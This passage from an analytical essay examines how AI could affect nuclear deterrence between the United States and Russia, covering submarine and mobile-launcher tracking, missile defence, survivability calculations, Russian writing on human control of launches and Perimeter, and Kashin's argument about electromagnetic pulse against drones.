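A missile submarine is the hardest target because water hides it from almost every sensor. Pimpale describes three methods that could work together. A moving submarine can leave a faint wake on the surface, which radar satellites can detect in certain conditions. Laser sensors in orbit could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028. AI would help distinguish a submarine's wake from ordinary waves and let the drones operate for long periods without a human pilot.

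These methods suit the open ocean better than the waters where Russian submarines operate. Kaushal and Dolzikova note that Russia's missile submarines increasingly work further north in the Arctic, and that three of them surfaced through 1.5 metres of ice in a 2021 exercise. Pack ice covers the surface where a wake would form and blocks lasers from above. Drones could still search beneath the ice, though they would have to navigate and communicate without surfacing.

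The attacker must also locate the submarine precisely. A one-megaton underwater explosion can damage a submarine about six kilometres away, according to Kaushal and Dolzikova. An hour-old position would therefore be of little use against a submarine that had kept moving, unless the attacker used several warheads to cover the surrounding water.

### Missile defence and Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the Trump administration's plan for a missile shield over the United States, includes interceptors in orbit. The closest earlier proposal was Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s plan that the United States abandoned because of its cost.

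Defences that intercept warheads in space, midway through their flight, must distinguish the warheads from the decoys travelling with them. AI might help by finding small differences in how the objects move, reflect radar or give off heat. But no software can distinguish a warhead from a decoy if they look the same to every sensor.

Orbiting interceptors would avoid this problem by hitting the missile while its engine is still burning, when it is a single large, bright and fairly slow target that hasn't released anything yet. But satellites in low orbit keep moving, so only a small fraction of the interceptors are close enough to a given launch site at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay on AI and deterrence, estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 interceptors, and that a modern missile with a faster-burning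 engine would take many times more. An enemy could also easily overwhelm the defence by launching many missiles at once from a small area. AI could make the interceptors cheaper and assign them to targets faster, but it can't keep them in range of a launch site.

Russia is also building weapons that bypass missile defenses, including nuclear-powered cruise missiles and underwater drones (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*). Interceptors designed to hit rising rockets cannot stop underwater drones.

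Golden Dome would therefore endanger Russian retaliation mainly in combination with a first strike, as Russian planners have long feared.

### Speeding up strike planning

A disarming strike is partly a scheduling problem. Weapons launched from different places take different times to arrive, and targets hit late may already have fired. If a launcher moves, planners have to assign another weapon to it without leaving another target uncovered. Kaushal and Dolzikova note that the American air campaign against Iraq in 1991 required 300 strike planners, plus further teams for individual missions. AI could continuously update the plan for a disarming strike as new images came in.

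The United States is already building systems that could help weaken Russia's ability to retaliate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon programme that connects sensors and commanders across the armed forces. The programme uses AI to organise incoming information and speed up decisions, and one of its five lines of work is to integrate nuclear command. It has many ordinary purposes and does not show that Washington is planning a first strike, but Moscow could see it as the kind of network a first strike would need.

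Better planning would matter most if the United States already had good tracking data, because that data goes out of date within minutes. It would not shorten a missile's flight time, and a president would still have to approve the attack.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation with illustrative inputs shows how much Russia's ability to retaliate depends on whether an attacker can find its mobile launchers. Suppose Russia has 150 of these launchers with four warheads each, and the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one it finds. If the attacker finds a share *f* of them, the expected number of surviving launchers is 150 × (1 − 0.9*f*). Suppose also that missile defences stop half of the warheads Russia then fires.

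| Share of launchers found | Launchers that survive | Warheads they carry | Warheads that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82 | 330 | 165 |
| 80% | 42 | 168 | 84 |
| 95% | 22 | 87 | 44 |

Finding 95% of the launchers instead of half would cut the surviving force by almost three quarters. More weapons would help the attacker less than better tracking. If misses were independent, firing two weapons at each launcher found would raise the chance of destroying it from 0.9 to 0.99 and reduce the 22 survivors to nine. But seven or eight launchers would survive even if no weapon missed, because the attacker would not have found them.

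The remaining warheads might inflict unacceptable damage by American standards but not by Russian ones. All three results are below Harold Brown's threshold of 200 delivered warheads. A Russian planner using a similar threshold would judge the mobile force inadequate on its own even if the attacker found only half of it. An American president would probably consider 44 nuclear explosions unacceptable. CSIS calls retaliation with just 30 large Chinese warheads "devastating against American cities". Russia could therefore lose confidence in its deterrent well before the United States had any sensible reason to attack.

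Assuming that the defence stops half the missiles is generous to the attacker. If each Russian missile also required 1,600 interceptors, and the total rose in proportion to the number of missiles, stopping 11 of 22 launched together from one area would take almost 18,000 interceptors in orbit, and stopping 41 of 82 would take about 66,000. The smaller number would cost $176 billion at Pimpale's hypothetical price of $10 million each, and under $2 billion at $100,000 each. The argument about missile defence therefore depends largely on how far AI reduces manufacturing costs.

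### Errors that affect every launcher at once

The table gives only averages, so it doesn't show how likely a disastrous outcome is. If the attacker again finds 95% of the launchers, and each launcher's chance of escaping notice is independent of the others', between 13 and 31 would nearly always survive.

Now suppose that the tracking system has a 95% chance of finding every launcher and a 5% chance of finding none. It might find none because Russia has changed its routes, or because the software was trained to recognise a type of camouflage net that the crews no longer use. If the system works, 15 launchers survive, but if it fails, all 150 do, and 300 warheads arrive after the defence has stopped half. The average is still 22 surviving launchers, but the attacker has a one-in-twenty chance of suffering damage well above Brown's threshold.

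Such shared errors are likely in an AI system because the same model examines every image. Peacetime tests might not reveal the fault if Russia held back some of its methods until a war. Missile defence has the same weakness. If Russia used a decoy that the defence had never seen, the defence might stop none of the warheads instead of half, in which case every figure in the table's last column would double.

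Shared errors can also work against Russia. Its crews follow the same procedures, so if the United States discovered one habit, such as a radio check before each move, it might be able to find them all. Moscow might not know this had happened. Uncertainty about whether the United States can track the crews could therefore deter an American attack but also make Russia fear one.

### What Russia actually has

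The example's 600 warheads are close to the number on Russia's real mobile launchers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* counts 198 of these launchers, 180 carrying the Yars missile and 18 the older Topol-M. It assigns three warheads to each mobile Yars, down from four in *Russian nuclear forces, 2025*, and one to each Topol-M, for a total of 558. Under the example's assumptions about hitting launchers and intercepting warheads, about 153 warheads would arrive if the attacker found half the launchers and about 40 if it found 95%.

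Russia also has 126 missiles in silos, which could carry 534 warheads, and 13 missile submarines. Each submarine of the newer class carries 96 warheads, six on each of its 16 missiles. If two of these submarines survived and a defence stopped half their warheads, 96 would get through, raising the total in the worst row of the table from 44 to 140. Four surviving submarines would raise it to about 236, above Brown's threshold, even after the attacker had found 95% of the mobile launchers.

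These totals assume full loads, but Russia's missiles carry fewer warheads than they can hold. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) estimated that Russia had deployed about 870 warheads on land-based missiles that could carry 1,254. Retaliation would therefore be weaker than these totals imply unless Russia added warheads, which no treaty now prevents.

An attacker hardly needs AI to find silos, because their positions are known, but it must hit them hard enough and soon enough. American warheads have become much better at this. Kaushal and Dolzikova estimate that improved fuzes could give the United States about 800 more submarine-launched warheads able to destroy hardened targets, on top of the 400 or so it had before. In CSIS's model of an American strike on China in 2035, no more than two or three silo-based missiles survive, even if China keeps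 all its silos loaded. Russian silos might do better or worse, but a missile still in its silo during an accurate attack is unlikely to survive, so its main protection is to launch before the warheads arrive.

### Whether an attacker could be sure enough

American strategy keeps a role for counterforce strikes, which are attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces, as a way to limit damage, and the United States has forces for the purpose, according to CGSR (2026), a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. Limiting damage in a nuclear war that has already begun is much easier than starting one and escaping retaliation. A strike that reduced the number of Russian warheads arriving from 400 to 40 would limit the damage, but it would still be a terrible failure if the aim had been to escape retaliation.

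To have a 90% chance of destroying all 150 launchers in the example, the attacker would need about a 99.93% chance of destroying each one, assuming that failures were independent. It would also have to destroy the submarines and silos within the same few minutes. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a low probability to counterforce alone defeating nuclear deterrence, partly because everything must be hit at once. It finds a combined attack more plausible, in which strikes destroy most of the arsenal and defences stop the rest.

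Decoys could make the task harder at little cost. Suppose Russia put out three convincing dummies for each of its 198 mobile launchers. An attacker that could not tell them apart would have 792 objects to hit. If the United States had 1,550 deployed warheads, New START's old limit, and held half in reserve to deter China, it would have 775 available, too few for the launchers and decoys alone, without counting silos. CSIS describes the same problem for an attack on China, which would use too many warheads if the United States held half its arsenal in reserve for Russia.

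AI might learn to recognise dummy launchers, for example from the heat of an engine or the depth of the tracks. Russia could respond with heaters and heavier dummies, or by hiding the real launchers in tunnels and sheds. It could also try to blind the satellites. Kaushal and Dolzikova report that Russia deploys the Peresvet laser, designed to dazzle satellites, with its mobile Yars missiles. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, say that new commercial technology could create new vulnerabilities in nuclear forces, but could also improve warning and make deterrents more resilient.

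Countermeasures only help if the defender adopts them in time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues from American experience that strategic forces may change too slowly to keep up with AI-driven research. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade, and the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Russia has also been slow to field its new Sarmat missile. One edition of the Bulletin's tables gave 2025 as the expected date of entry into service, a later edition gave 2026, and neither listed any deployed launchers. Dummies and new driving routines take much less time, so Russia would probably rely on these first.

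Sceptics and pessimists disagree most about what happens after a few years of this competition. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. CSIS, despite its bleak figures for China, concludes that limiting damage remains very difficult and that China's weakness comes mainly from its own choices about forces. Pimpale expects a state behind in AI to pay more for each new silo than its rival pays to defeat that silo. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* agrees that Russia is poorly placed, because it can barely compete in AI, but expects it to decline mainly because of economic growth elsewhere, which would leave Russia with its warheads but make its other sources of influence less valuable.

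Pimpale's case is more convincing as a warning about a long and widening gap in production than as a forecast that one side will dare to strike. A successful strike would need satellites, drones and interceptors that nobody has yet built in the necessary numbers, and all of them would have to work the first time. A rival would also see most of them being launched. Pimpale expects governments to enlarge their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning and perhaps act against the rival's AI projects even if they only believe that such a strike will become possible.

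### Silos, early strikes and warning time

Russia may already be moving towards faster forces. In *Russia's Nuclear Deterrent and Its Weapons Procurement* (RUSI, October 2026), Sidharth Kaushal expects Russia to improve the quality of its arsenal rather than greatly increase its size. He predicts more investment in accurate silo-based missiles such as the Sarmat, hypersonic glide vehicles, and options for striking early. Mobile launchers and submarines would become less central and serve mainly as a reserve for retaliation. Russia would also develop lasers and electronic weapons against the satellites that support American intelligence and missile defence.

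Kaushal bases this forecast on Russian doctrinal preferences, limited industrial resources and changing perceptions of threat. AI-assisted tracking would give Russia more reason to make the same choices. If mobile launchers and submarines become easier to find, hiding protects them less, and a silo offers a quick launch and reliable communications for less money. The Sarmat can carry up to ten warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile*, so a few missiles launched before they were destroyed could do great damage.

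Relying on silo-based missiles would make Russia more dependent on warning. A hidden mobile launcher or submarine can wait until Russia is certain that it has come under nuclear attack, but silo missiles may have to be launched before the first warhead lands, because very few might be left if they waited. If all of Russia's silo missiles were launched in time with full loads, 267 warheads would get past a defence that stopped half, enough to meet Brown's standard without any mobile launchers or submarines. If the missiles carried the same proportion of their full load as the land force did in 2025, the number would be about 185.

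Russia could have very little time to respond to an attack. Kaushal and Dolzikova cite a 2023 article by A. G. Semyonov, a former commander in Russia's aerospace forces, who estimated that missiles launched from submarines in the Barents Sea or from bases in Europe would give Russia five to seven minutes of warning, and that its command system needs at least seven minutes to respond. These figures apply mainly to strikes on command posts near Moscow. To hit Russia's missile silos that quickly, American submarines would have to enter the most heavily defended Russian waters, which Kaushal and Dolzikova consider unlikely.

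An attacker might therefore hit command posts first, to delay the launch order, and the silos later. Russia has a backup system called Perimeter for transmitting the order if the normal links fail, but in the early 2000s its slowest procedure took 40 minutes, and missiles from the United States could reach the silos in 30. Kaushal and Dolzikova think that even a much-improved response time of ten minutes could cause problems if enough weapons arrived before then.

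AI could shorten this period further by helping an attacker prepare and coordinate strikes faster. It could also help Russia's own officers interpret sensor data sooner. But the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that people under pressure tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment. With more of its arsenal in silos, Russia would have less time to discover that an alarm was false.

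An early-strike option could also mean firing on evidence that the United States was preparing an attack, before it had launched any missiles. Paragraph 19(a) of the 2024 text does not cover such a strike, because it requires reliable data that a launch has taken place. Kaushal expects Russia to keep mobile launchers and submarines in reserve, which would make waiting for that data less dangerous as long as Moscow still believed that the Americans could not find them.

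## What Russian officers, officials and scholars write about AI and nuclear weapons

Russian leaders have publicly treated foreign military AI as a threat since at least 2020, and officers in the nuclear forces insist that people must keep control of a launch. None of their best-known statements comes close to calling an American lead in AI a reason to use nuclear weapons. The boldest claims connecting the two come from scholars and columnists, who do not make policy.

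### Whose words carry weight

The president's statements carry the most weight, because under paragraph 20 of the 2024 text he decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Statements by ministers and ministry documents come next. In *Russian military debates AI development and use*, Bendett (2023) found only one public Defence Ministry document that covers AI across the armed forces, released in March 2023. That document upholds human control over many military uses of AI, and is probably the concept for AI-enabled weapons that the ministry adopted in July 2022.

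Officers argue about future wars in *Voennaya Mysl* ("Military Thought"), the main journal of the General Staff. Their articles are not binding, but some of their ideas later appear in official texts. Minic traced much of the 2024 nuclear doctrine to arguments officers had made in military journals since 2022.

Researchers at state institutes are further from power. Dmitry Stefanovich works at IMEMO, an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, and Vasily Kashin directs a centre at the Higher School of Economics, a state university in Moscow. Neither speaks for the government. Newspaper columns carry the least authority, even when the columnist holds such a post.

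Nothing in the journal, the institutes' publications or the newspapers is policy, and it is hard to guess which proposals will become policy. In 2023 the scholar Sergey Karaganov urged Russia to lower its nuclear threshold. Putin publicly declined, but lowered it a year later.

### What officials have said

Putin said in 2019 that anyone who secured a monopoly in AI would "become the ruler of the world". At a Security Council meeting in December 2020 he said that neutralising the threats from AI in the world's leading armed forces was a very important and sensitive task, but he did not say how it should be done. Paragraph 15 of the 2024 doctrine uses similar language when it lists the military dangers that nuclear deterrence should "neutralize", but the list does not include AI.

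According to Bendett, Defence Ministry officials said in 2021 that leading countries, particularly the United States, saw AI as a "means of achieving global domination". They concluded that Russia had to take a leading position in AI itself. Chatham House (2021) reports that Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, called in the same period for AI in the weapons that would shape the future armed forces. Vasily Yelistratov, who headed the ministry's AI department, said that the war of the future would be a war of machines.

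Most of these statements are arguments for spending money on Russian AI. Putin has said that Russia's sovereignty, security and viability depend on its results in the field. He was urging Russians to develop the technology at home, a policy Moscow calls technological sovereignty, though his words sound like those of the nuclear documents. His military examples concern speed. He has argued that commanders need AI's help, above all at the tactical level, because they may have only minutes or seconds to decide. At the end of 2022 he asked for more AI at every level of military decision-making, and said recent months had shown that fast, almost automatic weapons were the most effective. Until then, Russian forces had made little visible use of AI in Ukraine.

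In autumn 2026 Putin was still warning that AI could do harm, including in military affairs, according to *Страшнее ядерной бомбы* (2026), an article published on 28 November in the Moscow weekly Argumenty i Fakty. The headline's claim that AI is more terrible than a nuclear bomb is much stronger than Putin's warning and comes from the military commentator Yuri Knutov.

American statements have given Russian officials many reasons to worry. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that America's technological lead was shrinking and that AI would be central to restoring it. Later official US documents named Russia and China as competitors whose AI threatened the United States. Washington and Moscow could therefore each cite the other's programme to justify their own. Often neither knew whether a project in the other country was civilian or military, or meant for attack or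 defence.

But the two governments describe the threat differently. American documents from the first Trump administration onwards increasingly presented AI as a contest between democratic and authoritarian values, with China as the main rival. Russian officials talk more about the military balance and Western attempts to hold Russia back. In 2022, for example, Dmitry Medvedev accused the West of imposing a technological blockade and luring away Russian IT specialists.

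This Russian emphasis on balance matches the broad meaning of strategic stability. Sergey Lavrov said in 2018 that American plans to put weapons in space affected strategic stability "no less than nuclear weapons".

Russia also seeks some of the capabilities it fears in others' hands. Chatham House found that Russian work on military AI prioritizes technologies that can disable an adversary's command, control and communications. If the United States used such technologies against Russia's nuclear command, the attack could meet the command clause.

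### The General Staff's journal

In January 2021 Colonel General Vladimir Zarudnitskiy, the head of the General Staff Academy, wrote in *Voennaya Mysl* that Russia should introduce AI that can learn by itself and analyse large amounts of data. He wanted it for tasks ranging from intelligence and weapons control to strategic forecasting and decision-making. Fink (2021), in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare*, also quotes his claim that AI was contributing to new ways of using the armed forces, including "an operation of strategic deterrent forces". These forces include Russia's nuclear forces, so Zarudnitskiy evidently expected AI to affect how they would fight. He does not explain how in this passage, which concerns what Russia could do with AI rather than how it should answer an American lead.

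The journal's April 2021 issue carried a longer article by Vasily Burenok, a reserve major general and president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences. Burenok used to head a Defence Ministry institute that studies which weapons Russia should develop and buy. More than ten years earlier, he had led research on using precision strikes to control escalation, an idea that later entered Russian doctrine. His article is a general primer on military AI, and Fink considers it one of the few serious Russian analyses on a subject that gets a lot of excited press coverage.

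Burenok complains that Russian journalists and officers call almost any programmed device AI. He distinguishes automation, in which a machine follows rules people wrote in advance, from "intellectualization". An intellectual system makes decisions with incomplete information in a changing situation. It also learns, and can improve its own software when its rules do not cover a case. By this distinction, a warning computer that compares a radar track with stored missile trajectories would be automated. To count as AI, it would have to make a sound judgement about a track unlike any it had seen.

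He thinks that AI for a single weapon is easier to build than AI for commanding troops, because the weapon's task is much narrower. Situations in battle do not repeat, so nobody can write rules for all of them, and automation can only prepare information for a commander. The same reasoning applies more strongly to nuclear war, because engineers have many recordings of test launches and false alarms but none of a real disarming strike to train a system on.

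The article lists nine military uses of AI. The list is not specific to nuclear forces, so the table's last column adds how each use could affect them.

| Area | What Burenok has in mind | Possible effect on nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|
| Technical condition of equipment | Predicting and preventing accidents | Keeping ageing missiles ready |
| Robotics | Machines with different degrees of autonomy | Following submarines with underwater drones |
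| Reconnaissance | Combining many sources into one picture | Finding mobile launchers |
| Command of forces | Drafting orders as the situation changes | Assigning new targets during a strike |
| Forecasting | Predicting politics and enemy actions | Judging whether an attack is coming |
| Cyber operations | Attacking enemy systems and finding weaknesses in one's own | Disrupting or protecting launch communications |
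| Information warfare | Propaganda and automated accounts | Misleading leaders in a crisis |
| Logistics | Planning repairs and deliveries | Supplying launchers that have left their bases |
| Weapons development | Studying technical documents to foresee new weapons | Designing better missiles or interceptors |

Reconnaissance, command and cyber operations would do most to help an attacker prevent Russian retaliation. Burenok says that developers worldwide give priority to AI that combines intelligence to identify targets, controls groups of robots and assigns targets to weapons. These functions would also help an attacker hunt mobile launchers. He adds that a working quantum computer could break an enemy's military encryption almost instantly. That would threaten launch communications even without AI.

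Burenok names the United States and China as the leaders of a new technological race, but he describes only American programmes and avoids comparing them with Russia's. Fink notes that Russian civilian AI lagged behind both countries', so the comparison would have been uncomfortable.

Parts of the article are out of date. Burenok considered it irrational to build one system for a wide range of tasks, because it would cost too much and work less well than specialised systems. Commercial developers have since built such systems in the form of large language models. These models have also largely removed one of the five obstacles to military AI that he named, which was getting a machine and an officer to communicate in ordinary language. The other four, such as modelling how people reason in combat, are closer to the difficulties that still matter. Burenok probably underestimated how soon a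 general advance in civilian AI could help a military rival.

Burenok ends by warning that a designer who lets any system, however perfect, plan its own behaviour and alter its own algorithms is taking humanity along "a very risky path". This fits awkwardly with the rest of the article, where he wants Russia to master true AI and treats a system's ability to rewrite its own software as part of what makes it intelligent. He doesn't apply the warning to nuclear launch, but it would be strange to exempt the decision where a mistake would do the most harm.

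Some retired officers see AI as a means of deterrence in its own right. A NATO Defense College review describes an article by two retired colonels, G. Vokin and M. Makarov, on how AI and "distance cybernetic weapons" could contribute to both nuclear and non-nuclear deterrence. The review suggests that a larger role for non-nuclear deterrence might raise the nuclear threshold. If Russia could threaten serious damage with cyberattacks or precision missiles, it could use those before nuclear weapons. The 2024 revision lowered the published threshold, which suggests either that Russia does not yet have enough such weapons or that it wanted the nuclear threat for other reasons.

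### Keeping people in the launch chain

AI already has a place in Russia's nuclear forces. The online encyclopaedia of the Strategic Missile Forces, which operate the land-based missiles, has an entry on military AI that lists decision support, missile guidance and expert systems (programs that apply stored specialist knowledge to a problem) as the relevant fields. In an early article for RIAC, Stefanovich describes some modest examples. In 2015 Russian researchers proposed an automated supply system for mobile missile units that would reduce how much information the units had to transmit. In 2018 others published a neural network, tested on civilian air conditioners, that predicts the remaining working life of missile equipment.

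The uses closer to a launch are more sensitive. Stefanovich expects AI to help warning officers judge an attack's size, source and likely purpose. It could also help commanders move forces out of the way and plan retaliation, guide hypersonic gliders, make decoys behave more convincingly and steer the Poseidon underwater drone. He believes such uses can strengthen strategic stability because they make Russian weapons more likely to survive and get past missile defences. Much the same technology can weaken Russia's second strike if the United States uses it.

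Colonel General Sergei Karakayev, who has long commanded the Strategic Missile Forces, distinguishes automated systems from automatic ones. The system that delivers launch orders is automated, meaning machines handle the order but people have to act on it. An automatic system would carry out the order by itself. Knowt's *Russian thinking on AI integration*, a set of study notes, records this distinction and says that Russian military scholars broadly agree. One of them, Igor Fazletdinov, holds that no level of AI should exclude people from controlling nuclear weapons.

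Russian officers describe the same division of labour in missile warning and defence. When Russian radars detected a North Korean launch in March 2022, the equipment worked automatically, but personnel analysed the missile's flight and made the final decision on whether the launch was real, according to *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*. The Don-2N radar near Moscow can follow more than 100 complex ballistic targets by itself, as Knowt also notes, but its operators have to press a button to fire interceptors.

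This is good evidence about normal practice but weaker evidence about a crisis. Russian officers have time to think during a North Korean test, because the missile is not heading for Moscow and they have no reply to prepare.

Russian opinion is more divided on conventional weapons. The Defence Ministry holds that a human commander always makes the final decision. Some of its researchers defend this by arguing that a neural network will miss the inventive and risky solutions a commander under stress might find, because experts and manuals limit the sample it learns from. Other Russian experts expect robots to take over combat decisions eventually. In 2020 the deputy director of Russia's Advanced Research Foundation, which funds experimental military technology, said that robots would replace human fighters because they act faster and more accurately. Bendett doubts whether a person can still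 make the right final decision as fighting speeds up.

Stefanovich raises the related problem that officers in the nuclear forces could keep their place in the procedure but base their whole view of the situation on a machine's conclusions. For example, a warning officer might have five minutes to respond when an AI system reports a 97% probability of an attack. The officer would still decide whether to press the button, so the system would remain automated in Karakayev's sense. But an officer who could not check the estimate in that time would have little else to base the decision on. An enemy could also corrupt the data, so that the officer, though still in place, would be judging a false picture.

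#### Perimeter

Perimeter, the backup system for launch orders, is the clearest test of the Russian commitment. Soviet leaders built it because they feared that an American strike on Moscow would kill everyone able to order a launch. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes how it works. Someone activates the system during a crisis. If a command centre outside Moscow then loses contact with the Kremlin, a machine checks the air above the capital for flashes and a surge in radioactivity. If it finds them, all the remaining Soviet missiles fly at the United States.

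In this account, people make only the first decision. Stefanovich disagrees, saying that a human always remains in the chain. He considers fully autonomous launch through Perimeter theoretically possible, and sees the system as another channel of command that works with rockets that transmit launch signals. The commander of the Strategic Missile Forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was on "combat duty", which confirms that it exists but doesn't establish how much it does by itself.

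Perimeter does not need modern AI, since the sequence just described is a short set of rules. In Burenok's terms it would be automation. Its main benefit is that leaders who trust it to retaliate even after they are dead have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. They would trust it less if they came to believe that American AI could find its communications or imitate its signals.

Stefanovich writes that fully automatic retaliation is technically feasible, and that delegating authority to machines could be considered again if strategic stability deteriorated quickly. An American AI advantage might therefore lead Russia to give machines more control over a launch long before it led anyone in Moscow to consider striking first. This would make an accident more likely even if the published conditions for nuclear use did not change.

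#### Disagreement over a common rule

*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a comparison of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, found that all of them emphasise human oversight of nuclear decisions. All five also want to use AI to detect threats early and support decisions. It is unclear how far they agree on what keeping "humans in the loop" means.

The United States wrote such a commitment into its 2022 nuclear policy review and pressed other states to adopt one. In *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, Stefanovich (2025) calls this effort rather cynical. He cites the American military's own interest in AI for nuclear command, and a contract for software from the defence company Anduril to process data from military satellites. He also objects that Washington ignores how sensitive the subject is.

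The charge of cynicism is unfair on one point, because a government can use AI to sort satellite data and still require a president to order a launch. This is roughly what Karakayev says Russia does. The sensitivity of command systems better explains Russian reluctance, since a government can easily promise human control but would have to show a rival how launch orders travel to prove it. If Russia fears for its command system, it has good reason to keep this secret. Stefanovich himself favours some openness about the steps between operators and weapons, and about how officers use decision-support systems in early warning.

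### When a rival's technology looks like a bid for superiority

Stefanovich's 2025 article also describes more generally how a technological lead could upset strategic stability before anyone uses the technology. He argues that whether a technology is stabilising or destabilising depends on how states would use it and on how large a threat others perceive. He observes that governments treat an innovation as a priority when they develop it and as a threat when an adversary does. A potential adversary's work on almost any disruptive technology, particularly in strategic weapons, may therefore look like "an attempt to gain unilateral advantage". The worried side responds, and its response alarms the other side.

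His example is missile defence. The United States developed and deployed defences without limits, Russia built new nuclear delivery systems to get past them, and Washington then cited those systems to justify changes to its own arsenal. Stefanovich thinks American policy makes such cycles worse. In his view, the Biden administration wanted to keep Western advantages in fields such as space, cyberspace and conventional hypersonic weapons while reducing nuclear arsenals. He expected the Trump administration to go further and seek outright superiority.

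If both countries halved their warheads while the United States kept its lead in satellites and precision weapons, the result would look threatening to Moscow even if every American step were sincere. Russia would have fewer warheads left to survive an attack, and the American satellites and weapons would make that attack more effective. Russia therefore wants arms control to cover nuclear and non-nuclear strategic weapons together, as well as defences.

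The argument is weakest where it moves from unilateral advantage to instability. Better logistics software gives the United States an advantage but hardly any reason to strike first, so it leaves stability in the narrow sense intact. Stefanovich finds that narrow definition incomplete because it leaves out fighting below the nuclear level. The criticism is fair, but it does not show that every advantage makes nuclear war more likely. If almost any new technology can count as a bid for superiority, a government can learn little from that label about which technologies to fear.

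Stefanovich also judges Russian weapons more generously than his general rule allows. He writes that Russia leads in deploying hypersonic weapons and that their effect has so far been mostly stabilising. An American planner could easily see the Avangard hypersonic glider as a Russian bid for advantage. Stefanovich could reply that Avangard helps a Russian retaliatory strike get through missile defences and so restores a balance. But American officials say similar things about their own programmes, and his emphasis on perception gives no way to decide between the two sides' claims.

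The argument is more persuasive as a prediction of behaviour. Russia responded to American missile defence by building weapons over many years. If it responds to an American lead in AI the same way, it will build new delivery systems, decoys and anti-satellite weapons. Nothing in the missile defence case suggests that it would use nuclear weapons in response to a lead alone.

Stefanovich discusses many uses of AI, including logistics, autonomous weapons, missile guidance and drone swarms. The uses closest to nuclear retaliation are analysing data from satellites and warning radars, and helping to command nuclear forces. He writes that the greatest threat where cybersecurity and space overlap is strikes on the systems, on the ground and in space, that control nuclear forces. He adds that these systems are well protected, including against cyberattack.

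Stefanovich proposes that states individually declare which uses of new technology they accept and which would always lead to rapid escalation. Such a declaration from Russia would reduce the uncertainty about how it would react, but Russia has not made one for AI. He cites the 2024 text as listing several technologies as military dangers, but it does not specify whether using AI to track mobile launchers would cross a Russian line.

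### Kashin and the electromagnetic pulse

Kashin makes the more radical claim that AI and drones increase the military value of nuclear weapons in local wars, in his Kommersant column "AI and the new nuclear era" of 11 October 2026. Kommersant headlined its notice of the column with the claim that AI could contribute to the wide use of nuclear weapons.

The argument depends on electromagnetic pulse, an effect of nuclear explosions that matters little in most discussions of deterrence. Gamma rays from a nuclear explosion high above the ground knock electrons out of the air. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, and they give off a very short, powerful pulse of radio energy. The pulse can induce currents in wires, antennas and circuits that damage or destroy them. People on the ground would feel nothing, and a high enough explosion would cause no blast damage below and little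 local fallout.

Kashin's reasoning runs as follows:

1. States did not use nuclear weapons in the Cold War because their battlefield value was limited and the costs of using them were enormous.
2. The value was limited because commanders planned to destroy troops physically, mainly with bursts on or near the ground. With luck, a nuclear artillery shell might destroy one company's strongpoint, at a terrible cost to the environment.
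3. AI and drones are becoming the main instruments of war, so controlling the electromagnetic spectrum now matters more than killing the enemy's soldiers.
4. A nuclear explosion is the most powerful means of gaining that control.
5. The restraints of the Cold War have therefore lost their force.

He also writes that the pulse mattered less then because the armies would have gone on fighting, even with communications disrupted for a time and air defence radars blinded. Their main equipment was protected against the pulse and designed to work even a few kilometres from an explosion. Kashin thinks this protection is an important reason traditional military equipment is so expensive and bulky. His argument also depends on the newer equipment lacking such protection, which is plausible for drones built from commercial parts.

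An article in the Moscow journal Russia in Global Affairs also supports the idea that armies are becoming more dependent on communications networks. It predicts that satellite and cellular networks will merge and that every soldier will have a direct link to the internet. Commanders could then control drones and precision weapons at any distance. An electromagnetic pulse could severely damage the ability of such an army to fight.

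Kashin calls the belief that AI is revolutionising war a dangerous illusion. He expects AI to be one stage in a longer transformation, in which countermeasures matter more than drones, and he counts nuclear weapons among those countermeasures. His position is consistent, but a nuclear weapon's electromagnetic pulse is most valuable while armies rely on unprotected electronics, and his own view of military history suggests that they will not do so for long.

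#### Protection and replacement

The Cold War equipment that Kashin describes shows that engineers can protect electronics against the pulse. Protecting every cheap drone this way would make the drones heavier and more expensive, and armies use them largely because they are cheap. But an army does not have to protect drones in flight if it has plenty more in closed metal containers, which keep most of the pulse out.

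Suppose two armies have 10,000 drones each. The attacker knows when the explosion will come and puts 80% of its drones in shielded storage, while the defender has 30% there. If the pulse destroys every exposed drone, the attacker has 8,000 left and the defender 3,000. A prepared offensive might exploit that advantage, but if replacements arrive at 1,000 a day, the defender is back to its original strength in a week. Russia would have become the first country in 80 years to use a nuclear weapon in war, in exchange for a few days of superiority. A defender that expected such an attack would keep more drones in storage, which would shrink the advantage before the attack began.

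AI that runs on the drone itself lets the drone keep operating when the enemy jams its radio link, which makes ordinary electronic warfare less effective. But it also adds delicate circuits that an electromagnetic pulse can destroy whether or not the drone is using a link. Kashin could fairly argue that this supports his case, because a stronger weapon becomes more tempting as drones get better at resisting jamming.

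#### Damage to Russia's own forces

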